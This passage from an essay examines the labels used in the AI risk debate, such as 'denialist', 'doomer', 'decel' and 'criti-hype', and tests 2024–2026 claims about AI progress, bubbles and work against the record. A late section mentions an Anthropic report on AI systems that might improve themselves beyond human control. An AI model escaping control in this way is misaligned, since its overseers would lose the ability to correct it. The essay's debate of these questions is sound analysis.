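He discounts most of the experts who might disagree. Under the heading "Wrong Experts", he argues that AI researchers are mostly not safety researchers, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits. His point about expertise is fair, but if doubters outside the safety field lack the relevant expertise, and most people inside it joined because they were worried, a consensus is almost guaranteed whether or not it is correct.

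Yampolskiy is more careful when he separates present AI from future AI. He calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing systems pose any risk, but thinks it reasonable to call doubts about superintelligence *skepticism*, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. This distinction is right, but he then blurs it by saying that people who accept the science and fail to act on it are often deniers too, a claim some writers on climate had already made.

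### Does the definition describe a method?

Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) tried to distinguish the two words clearly in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same arguments. They used "AI risk denialists" for people who dismiss the idea that the dangers exist, may call the chance of harm negligible, and hold that the benefits far outweigh any risks, and "AI risk skeptics" for people who accept that there is some risk but question how large it is and want more research.

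The survey's definitions are almost entirely about what a person concludes. Suppose Dana studies the question for five years, publishes her data, answers every objection she receives and decides that the danger is negligible. Her colleague Eve thinks there is some danger and would like more research, but she quotes only the experts who agree with her and says the rest are lying to get grants. By the survey's definitions, Dana is the denialist and Eve the skeptic. The Hoofnagles' five marks would reverse those labels because they describe how someone argues.

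Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say that skeptics are "grounded in critical inquiry", but they give no way to recognise critical inquiry apart from the milder conclusion it is supposed to produce. In the abstract, they also promise to sort all the skeptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so even the respectable ones are wrong by definition. They write in the introduction that the survey will implicitly reveal the critics' motivations, but later say that nobody can comment in good faith on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive.

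The survey is much better where it leaves out the labels and answers arguments. Skeptics had compared worrying about superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey quotes a reply that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Readers can assess this reply without deciding what kind of person made the original comparison.

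One of its footnotes shows how poorly the labels match people's estimates of the risk. Among the sources of skeptical arguments, it cites Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, for saying that things have a 90% chance of going well by default. That leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, roughly Hinton's lower estimate, and critics regularly call people who give that number doomers.

### Doomers before AI

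*Doomer* came to the AI debate from an argument about oil. In the mid-2000s, people who thought world oil production was about to peak discussed the consequences on internet forums. Barry Popik, who researches the history of American words, found a use of *doomer* from February 2005 on one of these forums. A member had asked others to name the best posters and label each as an optimist, who expected no effects, a moderate ("significant effects but we will live") or a doomer, for whom it was "all over for the human race".

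Some members called themselves doomers, and one started a discussion called "Being a happy doomer". They disagreed over the word almost immediately. In March 2005 one member rejected another's description of himself as a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. Peak Oil Debunked's *307. Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) describes at least two types of doomer, "the fatalists and the powerdowners". Fatalists saw no point in resisting, while powerdowners wanted society to cut its energy use before it had to.

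The gardening writer Toby Hemenway observed in 2006 that many people in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label of doomer". When he suggested that the end of cheap oil might bring hardship and unemployment but no collapse, hundreds of people wrote to call him a naïve optimist and a "cornucopian". He came to think that their certainty about collapse owed a lot to the old Western myth of an apocalypse followed by rebirth, but he added that this didn't show they were wrong.

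The doomers on the oil forums were wrong about the timing, since world oil production kept rising. Perhaps the word still carries some of that history, though most people who use it about AI have probably never heard of those forums. They are more likely to know the Doomer, a cartoon that spread from the website 4chan in 2018 and shows a miserable man in his twenties who smokes and has given up trying. By then people were also using the word about climate change, and scientists such as Michael Mann attacked "doomism".

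### Three meanings and one statement

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought the argument about AI to a mass audience, and during 2023 *doomer* became the usual dismissive word for people who feared extinction. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, from a group of specialists and volunteers who want to prevent AI catastrophes, separates three views that can earn someone the name:

1. Extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth guarding against, even at some cost.
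2. Extinction is highly probable, but people should still try to prevent it. This is Yudkowsky's view.
3. Extinction is inevitable, or so nearly certain that there is no point in trying.

The third meaning of "doomer", someone who has given up, is common when people talk about the climate, but few people hold that view about AI. Some people called AI doomers write to members of Congress, which someone who has given up doesn't usually do. According to AISafety.info, many people called AI doomers are optimistic about technology in general and make an exception for AI.

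Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, proposed replacing *doomer* with four terms based on P(doom). People below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from about 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". Few people have adopted these terms, but they make it clear that Hinton and Yudkowsky hold very different views. Bensinger also suggested separate words for what people want done about AI, because *doomer* tends to conflate that question with how likely extinction is.

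The statement on extinction published in May 2023 shows what happens when people move between the meanings of "doomer" without noticing. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation headed by Dan Hendrycks, coordinated it. Its one sentence listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a danger that the world should make it a priority to reduce. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the hundreds who signed. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Anyone who signed it sincerely was a doomer in the first sense, but signing did not commit them to either of the others.

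Some signatories were not doomers in the second sense. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, told the computer scientist Andrew Ng that he had signed both this statement and the letter asking for a pause but agreed that "the net benefit will be immense", according to VentureBeat's *The thin line between AI doom and hype*. Bruce Schneier also signed, but when newspapers reported that experts were warning of extinction, he wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction and had taken the statement to mean that AI was a serious problem like pandemics and nuclear war. That October, he and Sanders complained in *AI Risks* about doomsayers and "their hype about hypothetical existential risks".

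TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* links "Doomers" to this statement and the company leaders who signed it. A reader who takes the word in its second or third sense will think these leaders expect their product to kill almost everyone, and so must be either mad to build it or insincere in signing. But Amodei, who puts the chance of things going very badly at 10–25%, can consistently believe that somebody will build powerful AI anyway and that the odds improve if careful people get there first. That may be a bad argument, and many people who fear extinction think it is a terrible one, but it looks hypocritical only because "doomer" has changed meaning.

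People on the worried side can also confuse the two meanings. The statement is good evidence that many eminent researchers took extinction seriously, but a campaigner might present it as evidence that they expected extinction.

### Arguments for and against saying "doomer"

In 2023 people on LessWrong, a forum where many of those called doomers write, argued over whether to stop using the word. A post against it argued that calling someone a doomer turns an estimate, which new evidence could change, into a permanent part of who they are, and divides people into doomers and non-doomers, each with a side to defend. It also objected that outsiders chose the name and often mean it unkindly, and that the word is ambiguous. The author had assumed that a doomer was someone with a P(doom) above about 80%, then asked around at a party and found that other people meant different things. The post suggested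 "AI pessimist", or a longer description such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom". The inconvenience of writing out the longer phrase might discourage people from talking about each other instead of the evidence.

Several people who replied defended the word "doomer". One used it for a cluster of beliefs common around Yudkowsky's institute and found "AI pessimist" too narrow, because pessimism was only one of those beliefs. Another thought "AI pessimist" was too broad, because it would include Emily Bender, who is very pessimistic about AI but has no patience with talk of extinction. A third complained that the doomers kept changing what they called themselves. "AI safety" now referred to other people, and "AI notkilleveryoneism", Yudkowsky's deliberately clumsy substitute, had not caught on. This person argued that critics of a well-funded political movement need some name for it, and preferred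 a rude name to an inaccurate one if those were the only choices.

The complaint about the lack of a name is reasonable, but that doesn't make *doomer* accurate. The word covers both Hinton and Yudkowsky, so anyone arguing with a particular person still has to say which view they mean.

Others thought the word hardly mattered. One reply blamed social media for the tribalism and expected dropping *doomer* to have a negligible effect. Some people at organisations that work on AI risk were already using it among themselves without any hostility, and others had adopted it half-jokingly after someone used it against them. The post's author conceded that a group can take over an insult and use it until it no longer offends, but thought that even a friendly label would make it harder for people to change their minds. Neither side had measured these effects.

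In a separate discussion on the same forum, participants looked for a matching word for the other side, and someone proposed *deniers*. Another participant, who also worried about AI, objected that the word implied more evidence than existed, because climate scientists have a great many measurements and the case for AI doom rests on very few. A defender of the word answered that it was irrational for an informed person to reject even the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The objector agreed with the statement. The two were arguing about different claims, that the risk deserves attention and that catastrophe is likely, and *denier* doesn't indicate which one a person denies.

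P(doom) took on a similar social role. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* mentions the criticism that announcing a high number marks the speaker as a member of a particular group, and *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls the term a "shibboleth" that outsiders answer with words like *doomer*. The term p(doom) stayed mostly within the field until September 2026, when millions of people discovered it in a week, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

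### Criti-hype and the marketing charge

In a February 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined *criti-hype* to describe criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. If a company announces that its product will transform the world, and a critic agrees and says how frightening that is, both have advertised the product. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applies the idea to AI and also mentions social media and biology as fields where criti-hype occurs.

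The concept is useful because people who attack a company's plans may forget to check whether the company can carry them out. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, from a German art and design school, makes this complaint about press coverage of an open letter on AI. It says the coverage repeated the letter's dramatic claims uncritically and neglected surveillance and data theft.

But the term *criti-hype*, like *the hype about AI*, presupposes that the claims are inflated. If they are accurate, the critic who repeats them is right to be worried. LeCun (2023), then chief AI scientist at Meta, praised Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that magnifies "the imagined dangers of a new technology". The word *imagined* is stronger than the idea requires, because a critic might exaggerate what a technology can do and still be right that it is dangerous, as with a hiring program that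 doesn't work.

During 2023, a blunter version became popular, which held that extinction warnings are advertising. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says "The paranoia is the marketing" and quotes Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, who argued that OpenAI wanted doomsaying everywhere because it had the most to gain if people believed its product could remake or destroy the world. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reports that, after the May statement, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the companies were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'" The charge returned in 2026 in much the same form.

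The charge can mean that companies invented the fear, that they spread it, or that they don't believe it. Companies did not invent it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered an earlier suggestion that the worry came from Silicon Valley. It pointed out that the worry started with Bostrom in Oxford and with Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before technology billionaires did. At least some companies did help to spread the fear. TheWrap makes this more modest charge, arguing that firms with plenty to gain made the doomers prominent, even if the doomers may have reached their conclusions in good faith.

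It is harder to know whether the companies believed it. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treated talk of AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while the engineers at these companies pursued it as an entirely serious goal. She was in a good position to see this, but the engineers' sincerity doesn't show that their executives were sincere too. The companies also didn't all use the same sales pitch. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called stories about extinction "distractions" in June 2023, according to Mollman (2023). Gomez was selling AI to businesses and may have thought that fear would put them off.

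Each side also attributes the other's view to financial interest. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* argues that people have incentives for doomsaying. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it, and applies it to AI researchers who play down the danger. Both may be right, since an AI company can profit from fear, which makes its product sound powerful, and from reassurance, which keeps regulators away. Because money can push people towards either opinion, a financial motive is no reason to think that either is false.

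A speaker's motive affects how much weight to give their word. A listener who thinks Altman's warning is a sales pitch should stop counting it as evidence of danger and rely on the other evidence, but shouldn't treat the warning as evidence of safety. There is plenty of other testimony. The marketing charge doesn't apply to Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers, or to Bengio, who was a university professor, though their arguments might still be wrong.

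Hendrycks answered a related complaint that the statement drew attention away from harms people were already suffering. According to Popular Science, he said it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

### Decels and accelerationists

By late 2023 people were also labelling each other by how fast they wanted AI to advance. *Accelerationism* began as a critical term, which the British theorist Benjamin Noys used around 2010 for radical thinkers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by speeding it up. In 2022 a group of enthusiasts who wanted technology to advance as fast as possible adopted the word for themselves as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could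 have prevented was a form of murder.

*Decel* is clearer than *doomer* in one respect, because it describes a view about policy. An illustrator who wants to slow AI down to protect her job is a decel whatever she thinks about extinction. Amodei is a doomer in the first sense but not a decel, since he was building AI as fast as his competitors. Calling someone a decel doesn't presuppose anything about who is right, so "Dana is a decel, and she's right" makes sense. But the word is contemptuous, and it obscures how much slowing somebody wants, which could be six months or forever.

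On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. Many onlookers concluded that doomers on the board had thrown out an accelerationist. The board's choice of Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the next chief executive seemed to confirm this. Shear appears in PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, and two months earlier he had said he wanted AI development to slow down a great deal. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back.

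Shear had by then said publicly that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review it commissioned from a law firm, the cause was a breakdown of trust and not the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding. But Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, also described it as a matter of honesty, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety procedures. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but the two sides were not divided by whether they feared AI, since Altman had signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and so was also a doomer in the first sense of the word.

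## The charge of AI denialism and the record of AI progress, 2024 to mid-2026

By the end of 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots every week, and some writers had lost patience with anyone who still called the technology a fraud. They accused these doubters first of seeking comfort and later of denialism. The doubters had made claims about what AI could do, how fast it would improve and whether it would be profitable. Enough time has passed to check several of these claims, unlike most forecasts of catastrophe.

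### Fake or dangerous

On 5 December 2024 Casey Newton, who co-hosts the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay in his technology newsletter Platformer. He wrote that one camp thinks AI "is fake and sucks", and the other, which includes Newton, thinks it is real and dangerous.

Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year, and uses such as reproducing a patient's lost voice. This is good evidence against the claim that AI is fake. It is weaker evidence against the camp's other supposed beliefs, such as that chatbots will never lead to superintelligence or that investors will lose their money, since someone could believe both and still use ChatGPT every day.

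Newton associated the first camp with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, while admitting that Marcus hadn't said quite that. Marcus replied within a day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He thought human-level AI would come, but not soon and not just by making chatbots bigger. He called chatbots wildly overrated but also dangerous, since a system that can't tell what is true can still produce propaganda. He would bet a lot that returns from bigger models were diminishing, but he wanted a global treaty in case he was wrong. He said skepticism had brought him ridicule and hate mail rather than comfort.

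Part of their quarrel was testable. Marcus had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them right. Newton thought this showed that Marcus kept mistaking temporary failures for permanent ones. Marcus replied that the newer models had probably seen his published examples in training and still failed on slight variations. His objection was reasonable, and answering it required testing models on problems whose solutions nobody had published.

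*Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) examines whether actual skeptics fit the two camps. Benjamin Riley, who founded Cognitive Resonance, a venture concerned with AI and education, sorted skeptics into eight groups and put Marcus alone in a ninth. For each of the eight, he asked whether its members believed that AI is fake or that it sucks. He answered no for seven groups, including cognitive scientists, teachers and Emily Bender's circle, and "kind of" for the eighth, a group of journalists and bloggers who think AI may soon fail as the metaverse did. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only people from that eighth group.

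Riley is a friend of Marcus and counts himself a skeptic, so he may have described his allies generously. But his list shows that Newton's first camp was mostly a few commentators. The political communication scholar David Karpf fits neither camp. He says in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured.

Marcus also complained that Newton kept switching between AI in general and generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. That ambiguity remains. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that "AI" doesn't refer to one coherent thing, and that people who protest against it as if it did end up reinforcing the companies' hype. If they are right, the "AI" in "AI denialist" makes it even harder to tell which finding the person is accused of denying.

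### Mounk's three kinds of denialist

Yascha Mounk, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, used the harsher word in the summer of 2025. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, compares the arrival of AI to the Industrial Revolution and finds three forms of denialism in respected newspapers and magazines:

1. AI is incompetent.
2. AI is only a "stochastic parrot", which strings together likely words without understanding them. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues.
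3. People have vastly overstated AI's effect on the economy.

Only the first contradicts something established by then. Chatbots could already translate, write working code and summarise technical papers, as anyone could check by trying them. The second is a theory about how chatbots work. Mounk accepts its factual core, that they predict the next word, but rejects what people infer from it. The third was largely correct about 2025 by his own account, which says that both the disruption of office work and the promised gains in productivity were conspicuously absent. Mounk thought they would come later, and anyone who doubted that was disagreeing with a forecast.

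His main example was a New Yorker essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. It is fair to say that she should have tried it before making claims about its faults. But disgust isn't a claim about what a machine can do, and some people would refuse to use even a chatbot that worked perfectly.

The essayist Freddie deBoer replied angrily in *The Rage of the AI Guy*. He says that almost nobody thinks chatbots are totally incompetent, and that Mounk mostly asserts that predicted events will happen. He compares AI with the Human Genome Project, which leading scientists had expected to transform medicine far faster than it did. He also argues that chatbots can't reason, and mentions that ChatGPT had just lost at chess to a 1970s games console. That defeat also counts against Mounk's claim that chatbots "vastly outperform" Deep Blue, the IBM machine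 that beat the world chess champion in 1997, though deBoer doesn't discuss that claim.

DeBoer then guessed that Mounk was defensive because chatbots did most of his writing. Mounk called this libellous, and deBoer added a note accepting Mounk's word that it was untrue.

### From evidence to grief

In late 2025 Louis Rosenberg, chief executive of Unanimous AI, published "The rise of AI denialism" in Big Think. OpenAI's GPT-5 had received mixed reviews that summer, and commentators were saying that progress had stalled, that AI's output was "slop" and that the boom was a bubble. Rosenberg disputed that progress had stalled, citing a survey from 2019 and 2020 in which computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write simple programs, such as a standard sorting routine, by 2033. By 2025, AI systems were beating the best university teams at a world programming contest.

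Rosenberg then asks why the public believes that AI is stalling, and answers that "society is collectively entering the first stage of grief" because people can't face losing their place as the most intelligent species. He has moved from whether the doubters are wrong to a psychological explanation of their doubt. In a second version of the essay, published in VentureBeat as *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he calls the talk of a bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

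Rosenberg offers no evidence that anyone is grieving, though some people surely do find the idea of superhuman machines unbearable and avoid thinking about it. He writes that he is frightened too, as are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and none of the three has concluded that AI doesn't work. If fear produced disbelief in most people, the most frightened should be the least impressed by AI, but in this dispute they are often the most impressed. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* uses the same metaphor more carefully, describing its stages as a typology and not a psychological diagnosis.

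Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, noticed the same step in January 2026. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, he says that Rosenberg slides from *denialism*, the rejection of established facts, to *denial*, a reaction to discomfort. Rosenberg named none of the people he was describing, and Stevens thinks the word let him avoid grappling with their views. (The Discovery Institute is best known for promoting intelligent design against the theory of evolution, where it does reject an established finding. That has no bearing on whether Stevens is right about this.)

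Stevens is right about the slide, but he is too lenient with the critics. He says that "AI systems never improve" would be real denialism, and contrasts it with what most critics say. But some commentators were making a similar claim, that AI had stopped improving, and Rosenberg did answer them before he began discussing grief.

Mounk's critics made the same mistake he did. DeBoer says that belief in AI's importance comes from a "desperate hunger for deliverance", which is the reverse of Rosenberg's argument. A forum reply, *A response to Freddie deBoer on AI hype*, accuses deBoer of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. That accusation fits much of what both men wrote about motives.

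By mid-2026 the comparison with climate denial was explicit. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argues that liberals and the left now treat AI as the right once treated global warming. He describes skeptics retreating from "it's just a parrot" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's a bubble". People do retreat like this, but a sequence assembled from different people's statements doesn't show that any one of them changed position. The novelist Cory Doctorow was still calling AI "just a word guessing program" in December 2025, according to *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), and he also called AI a bubble in the same speech.

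Bregman also describes calls to stop building data centres as "the left's version of climate denial". He argues that companies would build them elsewhere. He may be right, but someone can want a moratorium precisely because they believe everything he says about AI's power. As with nuclear energy in the climate debate, the label is now applied to people for their views on a policy, not for rejecting a finding.

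### Had progress stalled?

AI kept improving, contrary to the claim that it had stopped. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable had scored 74.2%. Fable had tools, so the comparison overstates how much the model alone improved. Some of the original questions also had disputed answers. But in October 2026 an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on a refined version of the exam run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

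The results in mathematics are better evidence because Marcus's objection about published examples does not apply to them. No model could have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. Marcus's 2024 list of weaknesses that were not "remotely robustly solved" included mathematical reasoning, and at least that part of the list is out of date.

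His narrower claim was that more data and computing power would not be enough. He told Newton that if generative AI did improve, it would probably be because developers had added something else. Since then, developers have, among other things, trained models to work through problems in steps, given them software tools and run them in large teams. These results therefore don't refute his narrower claim, but they do refute some commentators' claims in 2025 that rapid progress was over.

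The claim that chatbots are parrots is harder to check, partly because of how its defenders use it. DeBoer says that it doesn't matter what these systems can do, because "stochastic parrot" correctly describes how they work. If so, the mathematics can't count against him. But he also says that ChatGPT lost at chess to an old console because it "literally cannot reason", which treats performance as evidence. If that loss shows that a system can't reason, solving Navier–Stokes should be some evidence that a system can. The parrot view has failed badly as a guide to what AI will be unable to do, though it may survive as a theory about understanding.

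### Is AI a bubble?

Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (June 2026) still treated AI as a financial bubble, in which investors pay far more for something than its future earnings will justify.

Bregman answers that customers are paying for AI, and Anthropic's revenue shows that anyone who said nobody would was mistaken. Its revenue was running at $1 billion a year in January 2025 and $45 billion by May 2026. The company later reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year before, in a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

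But the same filing disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The Next Web reported that five of the largest technology companies had together committed more than $3 trillion by October. The building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into spending more cash than they brought in. These commitments make sense if revenue keeps growing very fast, but could be ruinous if it doesn't. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth had already slowed from about 144% to about 47%.

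So whether AI is a bubble remains open, and a person who thinks it is one isn't denying anything established. Rosenberg ends his essay by saying that AI is real and not a bubble, but Bregman himself points out that the railways of the nineteenth century were both. Mounk makes a similar point about the internet, noting that the Nasdaq share index is now four times higher than before the crash of 2000. Still, people who bought at the peak were right about the internet but paid too much, and they waited about fifteen years to get their money back.

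### Work and the economy

Both sides can find support in the evidence on reliability. Bregman cites the research group METR, which estimates the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He gives about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. That is a very large improvement, but METR's headline figure is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. An employer who needs the work done correctly nine times in ten has to give the system much shorter tasks.

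OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The claim that AI can't do serious work is therefore false, though somebody still has to check its work on a great many tasks.

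DeBoer puts the second claim more strongly, saying that for critical work the problem is that hallucinations, or invented facts, happen at all. It makes more sense to compare an AI system's errors with those of whoever would otherwise do the job. When Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on simulated versions of very hard medical cases, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time (*Building Medical Superintelligence*, October 2026). That error rate still makes the system unreliable on hard cases, but it was much lower than the physicians' in the same test.

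One popular statistic about AI at work was misleading. A widely shared MIT study in 2025 reported that 95% of corporate AI projects produced no measurable return. According to Bregman, who relies on an analysis by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, this included the 80% of companies that had never tried a project. Of every 100 companies, then, 20 tried and 5 succeeded:

success rate among those that tried = 5 / 20 = 25%

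A quarter showing results within six months is much better than one in twenty, but three quarters still had no results yet, and it was not denial to report that.

People who said in 2025 that AI had not yet had large effects on the wider economy were right, and Mounk agreed with them. Since then it has had one very large effect, through construction and chips. According to Fortune, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. But spending on data centres doesn't measure how much more everyone else produces by using them. Some projects do show very large gains. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in under four months, with one engineer driving most of the work. He thought it would once have taken a team a year or two. But AI is strongest in software, and hospitals and law firms change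 slowly even when the tools are good. The prediction that AI will never matter much to the economy looks less likely than it did in 2025, but it hasn't been disproved.

### The five marks, applied to both sides

The Hoofnagles' five marks are supposed to identify denialism by how people argue. The table shows how the marks apply to deBoer, whom Mounk would count as a denialist, and to Rosenberg, who made the accusation of denialism.

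| Mark | deBoer | Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | None, though he notes that many of AI's promoters have money in it | None |
| Fake experts | None | None |
| Selective evidence | A chess defeat, and an error he found by looking for errors | A forecast that proved too slow, and none that proved too fast |
| Impossible expectations | For critical tasks, any hallucination is too many | Holds it against doubters that nobody can prove AI won't surpass people |
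| Faulty logic | Failures show that AI can't reason, but successes don't show that it can | AI is real, so it can't be a bubble |

Each man shows three of the five marks of denialism, so the marks don't identify which of them is wrong about progress. Another reader might score them differently, and a little selectivity is normal in magazine essays, which aren't held to the standards of scientific papers. Doctorow's line about word guessing also contains a fallacy, since how a program produces its answers doesn't settle how good they can be. That makes his argument a poor one, but a single fallacy is hardly enough to make him a denialist.

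DeBoer got some facts wrong, including his claim that hallucinations were getting worse as models grew more powerful. He had mistaken a few months of results for a trend. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its newest reasoning models invented facts about people more often than an older one did, but by the company's measurements, GPT-5 reversed this in August.

The word "denialist" is fair for someone who rejects an established finding, but not for someone who only made a wrong forecast. The computer scientists in Rosenberg's survey expected AI to take until 2033 to do something that it was doing within a few years, and nobody accuses them of denial. They had no established finding to reject. Predicting in 2024 that AI would never do original mathematics was likewise a bad forecast, but somebody who says in December 2026 that it can't, and dismisses each new proof as a trick, is rejecting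 a finding that anyone can look up.

### "Doom trolling" and "anti-AI propaganda"

Critics also developed new names for people who warn about AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling" in a New York Times op-ed prompted by an Anthropic report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious manufacturers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they are morally obliged to stop and to try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders.

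The argument has force against the companies, whose usual defence is the convenient one that somebody worse would build it anyway. But like the older charge that the warnings are marketing, it offers little evidence about the danger. One reader replied to Newport that oil companies had kept selling a product they knew to be dangerous, though another pointed out that they hid the harm instead of advertising it. The trolling label also fits only one side of Newport's own dilemma. Trolls say things to provoke people, whether or not they believe them, so a company that sincerely fears its product may be reckless or hypocritical but isn't trolling.

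Newport also assures readers, as a computer scientist, that companies can build very useful AI without any fear of catastrophe. Other computer scientists with at least as much expertise say the opposite. Concern about self-improvement also had some factual basis. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised it. Both the claim that this will lead to a loss of control and Newport's assurance that it won't are forecasts.

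In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more careful about sincerity. He says he respects people who honestly fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI and then spread those messages. That is a fair complaint against anyone who switches from extinction to data centres to child safety according to what polls well. But testing messages shows only which ones persuade. Ng himself says that job losses, AI in warfare and harm to children deserve serious attention, so the "propaganda" consists largely of concerns that he shares but thinks people exaggerate.

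Ng attributes it to an "anti-AI coalition" whose members include lobbyists, politicians, attention-seekers and AI companies hoping to hold back their open-source competitors. The group includes both people who want AI stopped and people who sell it. The word *coalition* implies that they are working together, but he doesn't show that they are.

Forecasts of rapid change deserve the same check as forecasts of stagnation. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, some observers predicted that it would immediately devastate office jobs, and Mounk concedes that this had not happened by 2025. Dario Amodei made a more precise forecast in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, people were still writing most of the world's software. According to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September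 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Amodei was right about the direction, at least at his own company, but his date was far too early for everyone else. If the computer scientists of 2020 aren't denialists for getting a date wrong, Amodei isn't a hype-monger for it either, unless he knew at the time that his date was unrealistic.

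## What happens when AI experts compare reasons instead of labels, 2022 to 2026

Nobody has directly tested how labels affect AI experts, but several groups of well-informed people have discussed AI risk for weeks or months under rules that left little room for name-calling. They had to state probabilities, give reasons and sometimes explain the other side's view. If labels are the main reason experts disagree, these people's views should have converged.

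### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants included 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of predicting world events unusually accurately. The participants deliberated in four stages, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute.

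The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts for that year, so it also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Everyone therefore had a reason to find out what the other side thought and to try to change it.

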